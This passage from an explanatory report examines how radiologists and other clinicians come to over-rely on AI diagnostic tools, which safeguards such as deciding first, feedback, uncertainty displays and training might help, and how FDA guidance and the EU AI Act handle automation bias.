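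Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plan to use both methods to estimate the software's effect on radiologists' skill. They have collected data on 60 patient characteristics and can use them to test whether assignment was close to random. A hospital that routes difficult scans to its best specialists would fail this test.

### Following acceptance over time

With reviewed cases from several years, a hospital can model how doctors respond to right and wrong flags separately. A workable model has one equation for each:

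log odds of accepting a flag = doctor's starting level + doctor's trend × years of use + software version + case mix.

The odds are the number of accepted flags divided by the number of rejected ones, and using their logarithm keeps the predicted shares between 0% and 100%. Case mix includes the patient's age, whether the scan came from the emergency department and how clear the images are. Experts reviewed only a quarter of the accepted flags, so each reviewed one must count four times.

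The ratio between the two sets of odds measures how well doctors discriminate:

discrimination = odds of accepting a right flag ÷ odds of accepting a wrong one.

In the earlier illustration, radiologists rejected 30% of flags in the first year and 12% later, whether they had learned or become more deferential. This ratio separates the two explanations:

| | Right flags accepted | Wrong flags accepted | Discrimination |
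|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 75% | 25% | 9 |
| Later, after learning | 95% | 25% | 57 |
| Later, with more deference | 90% | 70% | 3.9 |

Giving each doctor her own starting level and trend prevents staff turnover from looking like a change of behaviour. The model should treat doctors as members of a group, so that those with little data stay close to the average. Suppose the department accepts 38% of wrong flags, and one radiologist has accepted both of the wrong flags she has seen. Her raw rate is 100%. If the model gives the department's average the weight of ten cases, her estimate becomes

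(10 × 0.38 + 2) ÷ 12 = 48%.

That estimate will rise further only if she continues to accept wrong flags.

Adjusting for the software version takes more than adding a term to an equation, because an update can change the kinds of error doctors see. It may remove the obvious errors and leave the subtle ones, so doctors would accept a larger share of wrong flags even if they were just as careful. Including some of the same kinds of error in every year's test helps a hospital detect this. If doctors still catch those errors as often as before, the update is a likelier explanation for the increase than doctors becoming less careful.

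### An illustrative plan for one department

The invented department could combine these methods. For three months before launch, it runs the software silently, and experts review all of the roughly 133 flags. This shows how often the software is wrong on local patients and how often radiologists make the same mistakes unaided. Every radiologist also takes a first test on old scans. After launch, the department does the following each year:

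| Task | Amount | Staff time |
|---|---|---|
| Test scans read without the software | 40 per radiologist | 80 hours |
| Test scans read with the software's output, six of them with wrong outputs | 20 per radiologist | 40 hours |
| First answers recorded before the output appears | 500 scans | 3 hours |
| Blinded expert review | 460 scans | 77 hours |

The reviewed scans are the 66 with rejected flags, 116 with accepted flags, about 78 on which a radiologist found a clot that the software had not flagged, and 200 on which both found nothing. The whole programme takes 200 hours a year, or five hours per radiologist. It plants no errors in patient care, and after launch it hides results only for the seconds a radiologist takes to record her first answer.

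The department reports trends for the whole group and does not rank individuals. If one radiologist's unaided score falls by more than 15 points, she takes a second test before anyone draws a conclusion. After three years, the tests might show one of these patterns:

| | Right flags accepted | Wrong flags accepted | Unaided accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | 75% | 25% | 85% |
| Learning | 95% | 27% | 86% |
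| Over-reliance without loss of skill | 90% | 60% | 85% |
| Over-reliance with a fall in unaided performance | 90% | 60% | 79% |

The override rate could look much the same in all three later patterns. If unaided accuracy is still 85% but radiologists accept 60% of wrong flags, they can still read the scans but no longer check them closely once the software has given an answer, so a course on recognising clots would not fix the problem. If unaided accuracy has fallen to 79%, the department should repeat the test after the radiologists have spent several weeks reading without the software, to find out whether they recover with practice or need retraining.

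## What keeps reliance in line with the tool's accuracy?

A good safeguard leads doctors to reject more of a tool's wrong advice without rejecting more of its correct advice. If a hospital finds that its doctors accept most of the wrong advice and just tells them to trust the tool less, they may also reject more correct advice, and patients could end up worse off.

Suppose that a tool answers a yes-or-no question about 1,000 scans and gets 900 right:

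| | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Doctors' errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 90% | 60% | 150 |
| General warning | 80% | 40% | 220 |
| Safeguard that helps doctors spot errors | 90% | 40% | 130 |

The general warning stops doctors from accepting 20 wrong outputs, but it also leads them to reject 90 right ones they would otherwise have accepted, so it would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong output did at least 4.5 times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

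### What the research on clinicians supports

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 studies of what changes clinicians' attitudes, decisions or performance when they use AI. Each study had at least 30 participants.

| Factor | Findings |
|---|---|
| Clinicians' attitudes to AI beforehand | Predicted how often they accepted its advice in 10 of 11 studies |
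| Wrong advice | Lowered performance in 9 of 10 studies |
| Explanations | Improved performance in 5 studies, made no difference in 6 and lowered it in 2 |
| Expertise | Experts and others gained about equally in 9 studies, non-experts gained more in 6 and experts in 2 |
| Display of the AI's certainty | 2 studies, with mixed results |
| Reading order | 1 study, in which clinicians did better when they saw the AI's advice first |
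| Feedback on clinicians' performance | No studies |

Only the findings on attitudes and wrong advice are consistent, and neither provides a ready-made safeguard. Changing how doctors feel about AI might raise or lower their acceptance of its advice, but there is no reason to expect this to affect only wrong advice, and none of the studies tested whether attitudes changed performance. The finding on wrong advice supports making the tool more accurate, which removes errors without requiring doctors to do anything differently, although they may then be less likely to check the advice that is still wrong.

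The review is weak evidence about daily practice. Only two of its studies took place in real clinical settings, and 12 used simulated AI. Only one study tracked how clinicians' behaviour changed over time, and that study lasted two weeks.

### Deciding before seeing the tool's answer

A doctor who has to record her own answer first can't start from the tool's answer. In Xu and colleagues' experiment on skin conditions, physicians deferred to the AI more when they saw its answer first. Two other experiments give less reason to think that deciding first protects doctors from relying too much on the tool.

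Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, asked eight radiologists to look for significant prostate cancer on MRI scans. In the first study, each radiologist judged 75 cases alone, then saw the AI's answer and could revise their own. In the second, at least 30 days later, they judged 100 cases, half of them from the first study, and saw the AI's answer from the start. Biopsy results established the correct answers.

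The published rates of accuracy and agreement make it possible to estimate how the radiologists handled right and wrong advice:

| | Accuracy | Matched the AI when it was right | Differed from it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, before seeing the AI's answer | 63.2% | 74% | 39% |
| First study, after seeing it | 66.2% | 80% | 35% |
| Second study, AI's answer shown first | 69.6% | 82% | 32% |

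In the first study, the AI helped the radiologists get more answers right but also made them slightly worse at avoiding its errors. They changed their diagnosis in only 20% of the cases where they had disagreed with the AI. By a rough calculation, they kept almost nine in ten of their right answers when the AI was wrong, but corrected only about a quarter of their wrong answers when it was right. Deciding first may therefore have protected their independence but also led them to rely on the AI too little.

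Showing the AI's answer first moved the radiologists slightly further towards it, whether it was right or wrong, though half of the cases were new. On the 50 cases common to both studies, accuracy was 65.7% when the radiologists decided first and 64.7% when they saw the AI's answer first, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI alone was right on 70.0% of those cases.

Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, compared the two orders using PULSE, a language model they built that searches the medical literature before it suggests a diagnosis. They tested it on 82 difficult cases of hormonal disease. Five junior specialists diagnosed each case alone, then reviewed PULSE's answer and could revise their own. Another three junior specialists and three residents, who were still in training, had PULSE's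 answer from the start.

PULSE's main diagnosis was right in 47 cases and wrong in 35. The ranges below show the lowest and highest individual results:

| | Decided first (5 doctors) | Had PULSE from the start (6 doctors) |
|---|---|---|
| Right in all 82 cases | 48% to 56% | 45% to 62% |
| Right when PULSE was right | 79% to 91% | 57% to 87% |
| Right when PULSE was wrong | 0% to 9% | 9% to 40% |

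Doctors who decided before seeing PULSE's answer ended up closer to it than doctors who had PULSE from the start. They made better use of its right answers, but when it was wrong they did worse and almost never reached the right diagnosis, so neither order improved the use of right answers without harming the handling of wrong ones, or the reverse.

The two groups contained different doctors, and Huang and colleagues do not describe assigning them at random. Some of the doctors with early access may have known more about the cases that PULSE got wrong. Doctors who rejected PULSE's answer in those cases could still give another wrong diagnosis, so the lowest row understates how often doctors rejected it.

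The difference in accuracy between doctor and tool may explain why deciding before seeing the AI's advice had such different effects. Junior specialists working without PULSE were right in about 35% of cases, compared with 57% for PULSE, so they had good reason to change their minds. The radiologists were only about six percentage points less accurate than their AI. A doctor's first answer is still useful for measuring reliance, but these experiments don't show that recording one helps doctors recognise wrong advice.

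### Telling doctors how they performed

Before the second prostate study, each radiologist saw a page of results from the first. It showed her accuracy before and after seeing the AI's answers, and the accuracy of the AI alone. It also showed how often she had changed her answer after seeing the AI's, and how many of those changes were correct. She had to answer a question about the figures before continuing.

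Chen and colleagues expected the radiologists to adjust their reliance once they knew that the AI was more accurate overall. The radiologists agreed with the AI slightly more in the second study, but their accuracy on the shared cases did not improve significantly. They received the feedback at the same time as the reading order changed, so the experiment can't separate the two effects, and one may have offset the other. To measure the effect of feedback alone, researchers would need to give it to only half of the radiologists and keep the reading order the same for everyone.

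The kind of feedback may also matter. A radiologist who learns that the AI outperformed her by six percentage points has a reason to follow it more often but still doesn't know which of its answers to reject. She might learn more from seeing that she wrongly overruled it on most small tumours in one part of the prostate and rightly overruled it on inflamed tissue. Such patterns would be hard to establish from one radiologist's 75 cases, but a department could look for them across all its radiologists.

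The rankings at Penda Health in Kenya rewarded clinicians for resolving warnings, whether or not each warning was correct. Feedback meant to improve judgment should instead count how often clinicians accept wrong advice and reject correct advice.

### Making the doctor stop and think

A prompt can require a doctor to record a first diagnosis before she accepts the tool's answer, or to acknowledge a warning before she can continue. Penda's red warnings required acknowledgement but made little difference in the first month, so this requirement seems to have achieved little by itself.

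A more demanding prompt would ask the doctor to give a reason for her decision, such as the feature of a scan that supports the AI's diagnosis. In the CORA study, physicians similarly had to judge the cited passages before making a final choice. But every physician had to do this, so the study doesn't show whether it helped.

In their review, Jackson and colleagues do not report a test of requiring doctors to justify their decisions. A useful trial would randomly assign doctors either to explain their decisions or only to record them, and count how often each group accepted right and wrong advice. The requirement should apply to acceptances as well as rejections. If a doctor has to write a reason only when she overrides the tool, agreeing is quicker, and the requirement may increase the over-reliance it is meant to prevent.

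### Showing when the tool is uncertain

A tool can show how likely each answer is to be right, so that doctors know which ones to check more carefully. This works only if the likelihoods are calibrated, meaning, for example, that answers rated 90% likely to be right are right about 90% of the time.

Suppose 100 of a tool's 1,000 outputs are wrong. The tool labels 200 outputs as uncertain, including 60 of the wrong ones. Doctors spend 3 minutes on each uncertain output and catch 80% of the errors among them. They spend half a minute on each of the other 800 and catch 20% of the errors among those. They catch 56 errors in about 17 hours. If they had spent 3 minutes on every output and caught half of the errors, they would have caught 50 in 50 hours.

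Doctors may become less careful when the tool seems sure. In this example, they miss 44 errors, 32 of which have no uncertainty label. In one of the two studies in the review by Jackson and colleagues, displaying the AI's certainty improved clinicians' diagnoses overall, but they did worse when the displayed certainty was high, possibly because of automation bias. In the other study, explanations helped experts when the AI was uncertain but did not help non-experts. When a doctor and the tool are both uncertain, the doctor may have no better source of information.

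The wording of advice may also affect reliance. In another study in the review, clinicians agreed with the AI more often when its advice was phrased as an instruction than when it was phrased as a neutral description of the situation. Neutral wording might therefore reduce over-reliance, but it could also make clinicians less likely to follow correct advice.

### Training and practice without AI

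General training in AI has had disappointing results. In the Pakistani trial, 20 hours of it did not fully protect physicians from wrong advice. Jackson and colleagues found one study in which education about AI left clinicians' trust unchanged, and two that examined how much clinicians already knew about AI. Greater knowledge made no difference to clinicians' decisions in one of these and was linked to worse decisions in the other.

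Training about a particular tool's failures could work better because doctors would learn which outputs to distrust. A course might show radiologists 20 scans on which the hospital's software wrongly flagged a breathing artefact as a clot, mixed with 20 real clots that look similar. If the course showed only errors, radiologists might learn to reject every flag of that kind. Neither the Pakistani trial nor the studies of AI knowledge tested such a course, so its effect on doctors' decisions is uncertain. The hospital would also have to update the course whenever the software changed.

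Scheduled work without AI gives doctors practice in the skills they need to recognise a wrong answer, but it doesn't teach them when the tool is likely to be wrong. The colonoscopy studies give only indirect evidence about whether such practice prevents a decline in those skills. If the software caused the fall in unaided detection in Poland, alternating between days with and without it was not enough to prevent that fall. But the Japanese doctors, who also did some examinations without AI, showed no clear decline.

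Neither study compared doctors who had scheduled practice with doctors who used AI all the time. A hospital could make that comparison by randomly choosing half of its radiologists to read 20 old scans without AI every month, then testing all of its radiologists after a year. At 3 minutes per scan, the practice would take each participant 12 hours a year. Practicing on old scans is safer than working days without AI, because no current patient misses the tool's help.

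### The time that checks take back

Hospitals often buy AI to save time, and almost every safeguard uses some of that time. The prostate studies give a rough estimate of how much time it adds to have doctors decide first. On the shared cases, radiologists took a median of 123 seconds to decide alone, 145 seconds when they decided first and then considered the AI's answer, and 116 seconds when they had the AI's answer from the start.

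If the department asked for a first answer in a share *k* of cases, the time per case would be roughly

116 + 29 × *k* seconds.

This reaches 123 seconds when *k* is about 0.24, so asking for a first answer in a quarter of cases would use up the whole saving. The saving itself is uncertain, because the difference between 116 and 123 seconds was not statistically significant.

Other programmes have more time to spare. With the 44% saving in the Swedish breast screening trial, a programme that would otherwise need 1,000 hours of reading would save 440. It could spend 100 of those hours on extra checks and still save 340.

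If a hospital adds checks without allowing time for them, clinicians' reliance may match the tool's accuracy less closely. In one study that Jackson and colleagues describe, a time limit made clinicians less accurate when they worked alone. When they had AI, they made up for the loss by relying on the tool. This is sensible while the tool is right, but it leaves less protection against the tool's errors.

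Asking more doctors is the most expensive check. In the first prostate study, Chen and colleagues took a majority vote among the eight radiologists after they had seen the AI's answers, and used their stated confidence to settle ties. The vote was right in 55 of 75 cases, compared with 52 for the AI alone. In the second study, the vote was right in 75 of 100 cases, compared with 76 for the AI. Radiologists who formed their own opinions before seeing the AI's answers may have made different mistakes, which a vote could correct, but the three-case difference in the first study is too small to be sure. Few hospitals could have eight radiologists read every scan.

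### US guidance

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates decision support software that counts as a medical device. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the FDA's final guidance dated 29 January, explains which software does not count as a device. It replaced a version from 6 January, which had replaced guidance from 2022.

Software for health professionals falls outside the device rules only if it meets four criteria in US law:

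- It does not analyse medical images or certain signals, such as heart tracings.
- It displays or analyses medical information.
- It supports or provides recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on it.

Under the last criterion, FDA warns that automation bias can cause errors of both commission and omission. It considers the bias stronger in urgent situations, when a clinician has too little time to consider other information. FDA therefore treats software for critical, time-sensitive decisions as failing the criterion, however clear its explanations are.

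For other software, FDA recommends that developers describe the intended users and patients, the data the software needs, and how they built and tested it. FDA also recommends that the software point out relevant facts about the individual patient, including missing or unexpected data. It advises developers to put the most useful information first to avoid overloading clinicians.

Software that marks polyps or looks for clots on scans remains a device because it analyses images. A sepsis alert that calls for immediate action would probably remain one too. A language model that suggests diagnoses from symptoms and laboratory results could fall outside the device rules if it met all four criteria.

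FDA's guidance addresses whether doctors can check a recommendation, not whether they do. CORA's physicians could read the passages behind each answer, but many still abandoned correct answers when a passage seemed to support a wrong one. FDA suggests that some developers may need usability tests to show that clinicians can review the software's reasoning. But the guidance does not require anyone to measure reliance after a hospital introduces the tool, and its recommendations are not legally binding.

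### European rules

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Developers must also provide the system in a way that enables overseers to stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, which the article calls automation bias.

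The Pakistani trial suggests that awareness of automation bias may not be enough. A doctor can know about the bias and still be unable to tell which of the tool's answers are wrong. Article 26 also requires hospitals that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Hospitals could respond by training doctors in a tool's particular weaknesses, but the article does not require this.

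These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems. For AI in medical devices, the start date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*. The rules cover devices that an outside body must assess before sale, which include much diagnostic software.

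COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that systems already on the market in August 2028 will have to comply with the rules only if their design changes substantially afterwards. Colonoscopy software that a hospital buys in 2027 could therefore remain outside Article 14 for years. The rules could also change. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* reports that the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to make medical device law the main framework for such products.

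Article 72 of the Act requires developers to monitor high-risk systems after sale. They must collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life and check that it still meets the Act's requirements. Those requirements include human oversight (Article 14), so a developer could choose to study how often doctors accept wrong outputs. But neither article expressly requires developers to measure reliance, and neither sets a limit on how often doctors may follow a tool's mistakes.
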